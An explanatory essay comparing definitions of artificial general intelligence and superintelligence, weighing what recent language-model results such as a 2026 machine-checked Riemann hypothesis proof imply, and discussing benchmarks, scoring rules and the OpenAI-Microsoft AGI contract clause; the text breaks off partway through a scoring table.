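# AGI, superintelligence, and what progress in large language models shows about each

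## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that performs at about human level on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), means a system far better than humans in nearly all cognitive domains. Most current discussion of either starts from large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar products. An LLM first learns to predict the next piece of text, and its developers then train it further to carry out tasks. When an LLM does something few people expected, some people conclude that AGI, superintelligence, or both are close.

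On 3 September 2026, OpenAI launched a model named GPT-6 Astra. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that people who look back for the moment AGI was created may settle on "about this model". On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how often prime numbers occur. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, independent mathematicians reported a day later that several checking programs had found all the steps valid.

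Elon Musk and Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta, disagreed about what the proof implies. Musk said it showed that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that there is still no fully autonomous driving, although most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours of practice (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026).

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, explained the inference in more detail. He argued that the Riemann hypothesis is harder than the hardest intellectual problems in nearly every other field, so models that can prove it have enough raw intelligence for those fields. Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'* quotes him as saying the remaining obstacles are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". He also considers AI research easier than the Riemann hypothesis, so he thinks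 models will be able to automate that research and improve themselves. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, he expects this imminently.

Wang's argument goes from a language model to superintelligence without discussing AGI, which raises several questions. Are AGI and superintelligence different enough that evidence for one might not be evidence for the other? Do language models lead to AGI? Does AGI lead to superintelligence? The same evidence can matter for one question and not much for another. LeCun's point about driving is evidence that present systems lack human breadth, but it does little to show that a model with great mathematical talent couldn't speed up AI research. AGI also doesn't have to come first. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, describes a "seed AI" good enough at AI programming to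 start a process of self-improvement that ends in superintelligence, and points out that such a program might not qualify as AGI when it starts.

### Where the word AGI comes from

Some of the confusion comes from the vocabulary. Mark Gubrud, a researcher, wrote of "advanced artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that could serve wherever an operation would otherwise need a human mind. A fuller quotation on Stack Exchange shows that he was thinking of industrial and military operations.

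Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with the same phrase in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's article, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-authored. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel gives his account in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (2011). He was editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI", thought that title too controversial, and emailed friends for a better one. Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but he liked the other suggestions less.

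In that circle, the word referred to breadth of ability. Its users also expected machines to surpass the human level, but they had a separate word for what came after. Goertzel calls that level "an arbitrary point" in an interview with the science writer Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. The two ideas have since become mixed. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now say AGI mean superintelligence, or else something about consciousness. Breadth and level of ability are separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first LLMs were general but barely articulate. Agüera y Arcas concludes that AGI came with language models several years ago. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks today's machines are not yet general enough to justify the "G". Two people can thus agree on everything a model can do and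 still disagree on whether AGI has already arrived.

### How developers build a current system

"The model proved a theorem" is shorthand for the work of several stages, each of which adds something different. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in order.

In pretraining, the first stage, developers collect and clean an enormous body of text and other data and run it through a neural network, a large arrangement of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is an adjustable number called a weight or parameter. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. The usual penalty for a prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability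 assigned to the correct piece, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one in two and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. Training lowers the average penalty over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

The result is a base model. Its objective is narrow, but predicting the next word of a chemistry textbook or a court judgment well requires some knowledge of chemistry or law, so the model learns a broad range of information and abstractions during pretraining. A base model uses what it has learned to continue text. It may respond to a question with four more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

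Post-training makes the base model useful. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on chosen examples of the work they want. In reinforcement learning, they let it produce outputs and reward the good ones. The reward can come from human preferences, which suit tone and helpfulness, or from an automatic check, which suits mathematics and code because a computer can test whether an answer is right or a program works. Automatic checks are important to the argument about AGI because they let developers train a model on many attempts without a person grading each one, but only in fields where such checks exist. A proof written in Lean can be checked this way, for example, but a wedding plan can't.

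Inference compute is the computation a system uses to work on a task after training. More of it allows longer reasoning or more attempts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until someone grinds it and stays dry until it drowns. A system that answered immediately gave "sugar cube" and defended that answer. A system that first wrote out intermediate steps compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with the clues, then chose the coffee bean. The extra steps do not change the model's weights, but they work better when post-training has taught the model to reason at length. Gains from inference compute and gains from post-training are therefore hard to separate in practice.

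A harness, or scaffold, is the software around a model that supplies tools, memory, instructions and repeated attempts. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. A harness can raise a model's score considerably, as Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show. This test puts an AI system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the standard set-up, which discards the model's reasoning after every move, and 99.9 per cent under a custom set-up that kept the reasoning from one move to the next.

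Which of those numbers describes Astra's intelligence depends on whether its tools count as part of it. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, tools included, because that is what people will use and outsiders often cannot separate the parts. They concede that, awkwardly, a model then becomes more intelligent when someone builds better software around it, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator.

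### Three readings of "progress in LLMs"

The phrase "progress in LLMs" is loose. It can mean scaling alone, which is pretraining with more parameters, data and compute. It can mean the present recipe, in which laboratories combine scaling with post-training, inference compute and harnesses. Or it can mean the whole research programme, including methods that nobody has invented yet.

Many public disagreements about AGI disappear once each side says which methods it means. Suppose one researcher says that bigger models will never amount to AGI, and another says that the laboratories are on course for it. They can both be right if the first means scaling up pretraining alone and the second means the present recipe, which adds reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better tools. They have a real dispute only if the first also thinks that these additions will fail to supply what pretraining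 leaves out, and then they should be arguing about that.

Before 2025, performance gains came largely from pretraining larger models with more data and more computation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 they have come increasingly from post-training and from computation at the time of use. So even if scaling alone has stalled, that would be little evidence of whether the systems on sale next year will be better.

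Scaling alone is also harder to separate from the present recipe than the definitions suggest. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that over the past decade the compute behind the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, while algorithmic efficiency has improved about threefold a year, so that each year a given level of performance needed about a third as much compute as the year before. It attributes most of the efficiency improvement to the combined effect of many small changes. A laboratory that trains a model ten times larger will normally use better methods as well, so pure scaling is more common in controlled experiments than in product releases.

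If "progress in LLMs" means progress in the whole research programme, the claim that it leads to AGI is at its hardest to dispute and therefore its least informative. Genewein and colleagues allow that the current paradigm may reach its limits by the end of the decade, and they list paradigm shifts among the possible routes from AGI to superintelligence. Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the entire internet; it would be more compact than a human, would have read far less, and would learn better. His criticism of present systems also describes something a researcher might try to build. But if any future invention counts as progress in LLMs, no failure of LLMs could count against the claim that they lead to AGI. If the decisive method turns out to have little to do with language models, their contribution would have been indirect, through the money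 and chips they attracted or the help they gave researchers.

A striking new result usually tests the present recipe rather than the other two readings. According to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, Alpöge worked with an unreleased version of Claude and guided the early part of the work himself. Such a result is evidence about a post-trained model used by an expert mathematician. It cannot show what a larger base model would have done alone. Laboratories also publish little about how they develop their best models, so outsiders can seldom tell how much each stage contributed.

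### Two senses of "implies"

Does progress in LLMs imply AGI? In the strict sense, one thing implies another if it makes the other certain. No benchmark score or theorem does that for AGI. A sceptic who points this out is correct, but the question nearly always uses "imply" in its everyday sense, in which evidence implies a conclusion if it makes the conclusion more probable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate for AI safety, calling the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. A dead canary is a good reason to leave a mine, even though it does not prove that there is gas.

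Bayes' rule provides a way, in principle, to calculate how much more probable evidence makes a hypothesis. The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. As an illustration, someone might give AGI within five years a 20 per cent chance, which is odds of 1 to 4. If they then see a feat that is three times as likely if AGI is that close as if it is not, the odds become 3 to 4 and the chance rises to about 43 per cent. If the feat is only 1.2 times as likely, the chance rises to about 23 per cent.

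A surprising result is therefore evidence that AGI is on the way only if it would have been *less* expected otherwise. An event that is equally unexpected either way favours neither hypothesis. The Riemann proof did surprise people. Understanding AI notes that superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, had given a 10 per cent chance that any further Millennium problem (one of seven famous problems with a $1 million prize each) would be solved before the end of the year. But Understanding AI also describes a world without AGI on the way, in which models solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. The more plausible one finds that world, the less the proof should raise one's estimate that AGI is coming.

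People also misjudge how much to update their beliefs. In the week after the proof, the probability on a prediction market that P versus NP, another Millennium problem, would be resolved before 2028 rose from 5 per cent to above 50 per cent. Mowshowitz called this an overreaction, though he also thought 5 per cent had been too low.

Musk's statement that superintelligence *has arrived* is a different kind of claim, because it means that an existing system already meets the definition. Reasoning about trends cannot settle whether one does, since that requires a definition and a measurement.

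### The order of the steps

Judging a claim of this sort therefore starts with defining thresholds for AGI and superintelligence, checking whether a system could cross one without the other, and measuring present systems against both. The next step is to determine whether recent gains came from the model itself or from training refinements and tools, because the answer affects how far the trend can reasonably be extended. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and compute, also provide limited evidence about the trend. The opposing arguments, that language models lack some ability AGI needs, each have to be tested separately. The step from AGI to superintelligence needs its own evidence, so the two need separate forecasts. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a good case for testing the whole procedure.

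## Setting the two thresholds and checking whether they come apart

Everyday use of "AGI" and "superintelligence" gives no clear thresholds. Euronews (2026) combined the two terms when it reported that OpenAI was focused in 2018 on "artificial general superintelligence (AGI)". OpenAI's own descriptions of AGI also vary. Its 2018 Charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, while *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), uses "AGI", "truly general AI" and "superintelligence" without defining them.

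Anyone who claims that AGI or superintelligence is near relies on a definition, stated or not. Definitions differ mainly in which tasks count, which humans the system is compared with, how scores are combined, and whether "the system" means one model or many copies.

### Which tasks count

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". An advantage of this definition is that economists already measure the value of work. In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine earlier definitions, including this one, and pointed out that some abilities associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no well-defined price. A system might also be able to do a job that the law or its customers never let it do. The group, mostly from Google DeepMind, therefore judges a system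 by what it could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) add that a technology can generate billions of dollars without being generally intelligent, as the iPhone has.

Definitions of AGI also differ on whether it must be able to do physical work. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, proposed five tests for AGI, including working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, which would take a robot body. Morris and colleagues count physical skill as making a system more general, but treat it as optional. They require "metacognitive" abilities, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask a human for help, so a system that knew everything in its training data but couldn't learn anything afterwards would fail their test.

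Hendrycks and colleagues take their tasks from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory in psychology, which divides intelligence into broad abilities and rests on over a century of statistical analysis of human test results. They use ten abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Burnell and colleagues also list ten, but theirs include attention, metacognition and social cognition, and leave out mathematics. A model that is exceptionally good at mathematics but poor at social judgment would look better on the first list than on the second, regardless of where the threshold is set.

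### Which humans provide the comparison

Morris and colleagues sort systems into levels by comparing their performance with people's. An "Emerging" system equals an unskilled person or does somewhat better. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median adult who has the relevant skill, an "Expert" system reaches the 90th percentile of such adults, and an "Exceptional" system reaches the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everybody.

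Burnell and colleagues would instead test a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Hendrycks and colleagues use a "well-educated adult" as their standard, but explain that a full score represents mastery of all ten abilities, not a college degree. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as roughly matching the median human on most cognitive tasks.

Genewein and colleagues treat their median human as equivalent to the "Competent" level, but the two can be far apart. For example, the median human can't read Finnish, so a system that knew fifty words of it would beat the median human. To be "Competent", the system would have to read Finnish as well as the median person who knows the language. The same gap exists in law, medicine, programming and any other field that most people never study. Much of the work that people hope or fear AGI will do is in these fields,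 so comparing a system with skilled people is more informative.

Some definitions go higher still. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reserves the term in its briefing *AGI* for AI that does nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert would, including complicated projects that take months. The Charter doesn't specify which humans a system must outperform, but Morris and colleagues think its bar best matches their "Exceptional" level. They place Agüera y Arcas's view that language models are already AGI at "Emerging". People therefore use "AGI" for anything from an unskilled person's level to that of the top 1 per cent of skilled adults.

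### How the scores combine

Morris and colleagues count a system as reaching a level if it meets the standard on most tasks, so it can still be hopeless at one. People can be like this too, above average at most things but hopeless at one. Hendrycks and colleagues score ten abilities at up to 10 per cent each and require a total of 100 per cent for AGI, so brilliance in one ability cannot make up for a failure in another.

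Burnell and colleagues prefer to report a profile showing what share of the human sample a system beats on each ability. They describe one system that falls below the median on at least one ability, one that is above the median on all ten abilities, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten. They want further scrutiny of even the last system before anyone draws conclusions, because no practical sample of people includes the full range of human talent.

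### One mind or many copies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Hendrycks and colleagues adopt this definition. Bostrom distinguished three forms that it might take:

- A speed superintelligence can do whatever a human mind can do, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, a year of thought would take about 53 minutes.
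- A collective superintelligence consists of a large number of lesser minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many general domains.
- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as humans are smarter than other animals.

The form of superintelligence matters because software is easy to copy. In principle, a company with one AGI could buy more chips and use them to run a million copies, approaching collective superintelligence, or to run one copy faster, approaching speed superintelligence, but quality superintelligence would need a better mind.

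Genewein and colleagues count a collective of millions of instances as a single ASI, so they don't have to decide where one system ends and the next begins, but they also set the threshold at the level of human collectives. Their ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for 10 years. With 20,000 experts, that is 200,000 years of expert labour. The ASI would also finish in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The experts can use only 2010 technology, because otherwise they could, in theory, spend the decade building an ASI to solve the problem.

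They also considered defining an ASI as a system that performs just as well alone as with help from a large group of humans. They rejected this definition partly because it sets a higher bar, which could be much higher if people become very good at using AI.

| Definition | Tasks | Human comparison | What a system must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI in OpenAI's Charter | Economically valuable work | Humans, not further specified | Outperform them at most of it |
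| Competent AGI, Morris and colleagues | Non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | Median adult with the skill | Match them on most tasks |
| AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten cognitive abilities | Well-educated adult | Get full marks on all ten |
| AGI, Genewein and colleagues | Cognitive tasks | Median human | Roughly match them on most tasks |
| ASI, Morris and colleagues | Same as for Competent AGI | Every human | Outperform them all on most tasks |
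| Superintelligence, Bostrom | Virtually all domains of interest | Humans | Greatly exceed them |
| ASI, Genewein and colleagues | Virtually all human tasks and domains | Tens of thousands of experts with 10 years | Outperform them in much less time |

### A scale without steps

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without reference to humans. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent, such as a program, an animal or a person, takes an action. The environment responds with an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess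 one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess.

They then add up the agent's performance over all such environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\pi$ is the agent, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is its universal intelligence.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
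- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, a number between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

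The weights are based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They add up to at most 1, so the score also lies between 0 and 1.

The formula makes intelligence a continuum because it sets no threshold, and a slightly higher reward in any environment gives a slightly higher score. An agent that acts at random scores near the bottom, and AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, has the highest possible score by definition. Human level isn't a special point on the scale, and Legg and Hutter admit that they don't know where it is. They suggest that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from the human senses. "AGI" and "superintelligence" are names for regions of this scale, and people decide where to draw the borders. Genewein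 and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, conclude that the exact borders matter less than a large gap between the two regions.

The measure also distinguishes generality from skill at a single task. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue earns a very high reward in the chess environment, but that environment has a tiny weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe. Deep Blue earns little anywhere else. Legg and Hutter therefore rank it below a very basic learner that keeps a table of the rewards its actions have earned and usually repeats the best action.

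The formula has serious problems as a practical test. No program can compute $K$ exactly, so Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, generated random programs in a language with only eight basic symbols, treated each program as an environment, and averaged an agent's rewards over them. But they note that the choice of language can significantly affect the results. A language that makes lists easy to describe gives more weight to environments built from lists, so agents that are good with lists score higher. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and decision-making across many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to weight them. Different weights could rank the same agents differently.

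The formula shows that general intelligence can be defined precisely without a step at the human level, but not that real systems will improve smoothly. Genewein and colleagues, who say they do not use the measure literally, expect that the abilities of real systems may well be jagged compared with those of humans.

### A jagged profile, worked through

An invented example shows how much depends on the rule for combining scores. Suppose a test covers ten domains and the median human scores 100 in each. A system scores 300 in four domains, 120 in another four, 60 in one and 10 in the last. Its developers then raise the two lowest scores to 100 and change nothing else.

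| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the ten scores | 175 | 188 |
| Lowest score | 10 | 100 |
| Domains at human level or above | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mean when no domain counts for more than 100 | 87 | 100 |

Before the fix, people can be right about what the system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Someone who looks at the mean will say that it passed human level long ago. Someone who asks for human level on most tasks will call it AGI, because it reaches that level on eight out of ten. Someone who looks at its weakest task will say that it is nowhere near AGI.

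The last row resembles the scoring of Hendrycks and colleagues, who warn against taking a high total, like the 87 out of 100 here, to mean that a system is close to AGI. They compare the mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, and note that an AI scoring 90 per cent overall but zero on long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia. If the domain that scored 10 is memory, the system might draft an excellent contract on Monday and not remember the client on Tuesday.

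The plain mean also depends on arbitrary units. A score of 300 doesn't mean three times as intelligent as a score of 100. Suppose the test's designers recorded every 300 as 110 and every 120 as 105. Every domain would stay on the same side of the median human, and the domains would keep the same order. But the mean would fall from 175 to 93, so the same system would go from far above human level to slightly below it. The lowest score and the number of domains at human level wouldn't change. Percentiles of human performance, which Burnell and colleagues propose, partly avoid this problem, but once a system beats everyone in the sample, they can't show by how much.

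After the fix, the system is no longer below the median human in any domain, so it counts as AGI even on the strict rule. It is above the median in eight of the ten domains, and far above in four. The mean rose by only 7 per cent when the system became an all-round AGI, so anyone following the average could easily have missed the change.

Whether the first all-round AGI in this example is superhuman in those eight domains depends on how widely people vary. The AGI beats every human in eight of the ten domains if the best human in the world scores 115, in four if the best human scores 200, and in none if the best human scores 400. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks because present models already are, though they lack generality. How close such a system would be to superintelligence also depends largely on how widely people vary.

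### How far apart the thresholds are

Yudkowsky has long argued that the human range of intelligence is narrow. A village idiot and Albert Einstein are almost at the same point on a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees, even though people think of them as opposite extremes. Bostrom makes the same argument in *Superintelligence*. Human brains all have much the same design, so an AI that improves at a steady rate might spend decades below the human range and then pass through it quickly. Together with a jagged profile of abilities, this suggests that the thresholds for AGI and superintelligence nearly coincide.

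The history of games gives this argument mixed support. In 1967 the chess program Mac Hack VI played in tournaments against people at the level of a weak club player. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so computers took thirty years to cross most of the human range in chess. Programmers started on Go in the 1960s, and their best programs were still at amateur level in the early 2010s. Then DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, five months later. AI went from beating a professional to beating one of the best players very quickly, but it took about half a century to get there from beginner level. Both games are therefore evidence against the view that AI always moves through the human range quickly. But these results came before the enormous investment in today's models, and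 progress that took thirty years in the twentieth century may take far less time now.

Mathematics is a more recent case. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the leading language models as "Emerging" in mathematical ability, about the level of an unskilled person. A little over three years later, Claude and Alpöge had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge guided the early part of that work, and one theorem doesn't show ability across all of mathematics, but it is hard to call this crossing slow. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and its successor GPT-5 zero for long-term memory storage, so there was no crossing to measure in that area.

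These differences matter more than any average speed, because the slowest domains determine when a system becomes an AGI. Suppose AGI requires every domain to reach the median human, and superintelligence requires every domain to reach some much higher mark. AGI arrives when the last domain reaches the median, so the interval between AGI and superintelligence is at least as long as that domain takes to get from the median to the higher mark. The interval also can't be longer than the slowest domain takes to cover that distance, because every domain has reached the median when AGI arrives and some have already passed it.

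If long-term memory is the last domain to reach human level and then takes three years to become far superhuman, superintelligence comes at least three years after AGI. If memory takes as long as chess did, the gap is at least thirty years. When abilities are uneven, many other domains are already far superhuman by the time memory reaches human level, but memory still has just as far to go. The thresholds therefore nearly coincide only if the last domain goes from human level to far superhuman quickly. Fast progress in mathematics is weak evidence that it will, since the last domain is likely to be one where current methods work badly. An AGI might shorten the gap by helping with AI research, but that concerns the effects of AGI, not where the thresholds are.

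People who think the thresholds are far apart usually have the more demanding definition of ASI in mind. Morris and colleagues compare ASI with individuals, so a system that beat the best lawyer at law, the best chemist at chemistry and so on would qualify. It would fall short of ASI as Genewein and colleagues define it, because they compare ASI with organisations, which regularly do things no individual could do alone, such as designing and building an airliner. They concede that a system at human expert level across a broad set of tasks would already be a form of superintelligence, since no person is an expert in everything, but they place it between AGI and ASI.

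How much the organisational bar adds depends on the task. In 1999 Kasparov won an internet chess game against more than 50,000 people who voted on each move. A crowd playing chess is not much better than its best player, so a machine that can beat the champion can also beat the crowd. Genewein and colleagues allow for this by comparing an ASI with the best that a large group could achieve, whether through its best individual or a team of the ideal size. In research and engineering, the team usually does far better than the best individual. A million copies of an AGI might also form such a team, but large numbers alone don't give median workers the abilities of experts, and we can't infer from a definition how well the copies would coordinate.

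AGI and superintelligence are clearly different thresholds in principle. In practice, AI could reach them at nearly the same time if superintelligence means beating every individual and the last weak domain improves fast. The gap is likely to be longer if superintelligence means beating the largest and best organisations. Anyone who forecasts that the two will arrive within months of each other should therefore specify which definition of superintelligence they are using.

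### Superhuman without being general

A system can also be superhuman without being AGI or ASI. Morris and colleagues classify systems by their level of performance and by whether they are narrow or general. Among the superhuman narrow systems, they list the chess program Stockfish and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Genewein and colleagues also exclude AlphaFold from ASI because it works in only one domain.

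Such clear cases cause little confusion, because nobody expects Stockfish to do anything but play chess. Systems that are broad but have gaps are harder to classify. The invented system with scores of 60 and 10 is much too broad to group with Stockfish, yet it fails any definition that requires human level everywhere. Breadth, like performance, comes in degrees, so a grid with two columns has no good place for this system.

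These systems may matter a great deal before anyone agrees to call one AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including one that can engineer a pandemic pathogen and one that can run sophisticated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also list "Recursive AI", which can do all AI research and development without human input and produce markedly better systems. They think this could lead to superintelligence. If a system with gaps in its abilities could do all that research and development, superintelligence could appear without any AGI before it, as with the "seed AI" that AISafety.info describes.

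Whether that is possible depends on what AI research requires. A system with almost no long-term memory might write excellent code but still be unable to run a research programme, because it could not learn from last month's failed experiments. Its poor memory would then limit its other abilities, and AGI or something close to it would have to come first. If software around the model could make up for the poor memory, the order could reverse. Hendrycks and colleagues are sceptical of such workarounds, which they call "capability contortions". They argue that feeding a model longer and longer texts instead of giving it memory is inefficient and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context.

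Gaps in a system's skills can also be dangerous. Morris and colleagues worry about the order in which systems acquire skills, and give the example of a system that becomes very good at chemical engineering before it is good at ethical reasoning. A government that waited for AGI before acting could miss this risk.

### Where the choice of word has consequences

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. Its introduction describes superintelligence as AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

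The signatories did not ask for a ban on AGI, so a company could respect the statement and still try to build a system that performs like a competent person at every kind of task. But if the thresholds are close together, that company might train a system to be an AGI and end up with something much stronger. A law based on the statement would also have to specify whether "all humans" means each human separately or all of them working together, because the ban would begin with a system that beats every individual under the first reading, while a company could legally go far past that point under the second.

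Lawmakers can't assume that courts will adopt the researchers' definitions either. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review, covers 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI and notes that courts in many jurisdictions interpret legal terms by their ordinary meaning. For AGI, that meaning may be closer to Euronews's wording than to any research paper's. The review also gives an example of a badly chosen legal measure. In the 1990s, United States export controls defined a "high-performance computer" by a fixed speed. Computers improved so quickly that officials had to change the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls still became less effective.

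OpenAI and Microsoft put the term AGI into a contract. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows its history from 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. A great deal of money depended on the term, but OpenAI's Charter defined it only in general terms. According to documents that The Information reported on in December 2024, the companies had agreed that AGI would exist once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. Profit is much easier to measure than intelligence, but a narrow product might have passed this test if it were profitable enough.

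In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure to require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The panel's decision would have affected several parts of the deal. Microsoft (2025) announced that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with it until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI independently, but if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to limits on computing power. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first.

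The arrangement lasted about six months. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms that do not mention AGI. Microsoft keeps a licence, now non-exclusive, to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads that phrase as the end of the AGI clause, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that the clause is gone.

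## Measuring present systems against the thresholds

OpenAI and Microsoft dropped their AGI clause before any panel had to decide whether a real system qualified. A panel would have had thousands of test results to choose from, but few relevant to a threshold. AGI implies breadth, so the evidence has to cover many kinds of ability. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for gold, while AI models still couldn't reliably tell the time. Anyone who saw only the Olympiad result would have greatly overestimated how general these models were.

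A score also needs a fair human comparison. Burnell and colleagues want people to take the same tests as the AI, with the same instructions and tools. If a system can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures memory, and the people should be able to search too. The comparison can cover more than right answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, for example, compares how many actions the model and people needed.

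The system shouldn't have seen the questions before. Hendrycks and colleagues note that AI companies sometimes train on material identical or very similar to test questions, and recommend rephrasing the questions to check whether the score drops. Burnell and colleagues prefer private questions and an independent audit. The questions also have to be valid. Stanford HAI cites a review that found 2 per cent of questions invalid on one widely used mathematics test and 42 per cent on another, GSM8K. A perfect score on such a test would be a bad sign, because the model would have to reproduce the mistakes in the answer key to get it.

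Reliability matters because most work has many steps. A system that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time will finish a 50-step job without a mistake only 36 per cent of the time, if its errors are independent and nobody corrects them. At 99.9 per cent per step, the figure rises to 95 per cent. Two systems that score almost the same on a test of single steps can therefore differ greatly in how often they complete long jobs without a mistake.

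Many tests have a ceiling at or near human level. They can provide evidence for AGI, but a perfect score can't distinguish a competent adult from a superintelligence.

### The AGI scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues scored two real models on their ten abilities, each worth 10 points: GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
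| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
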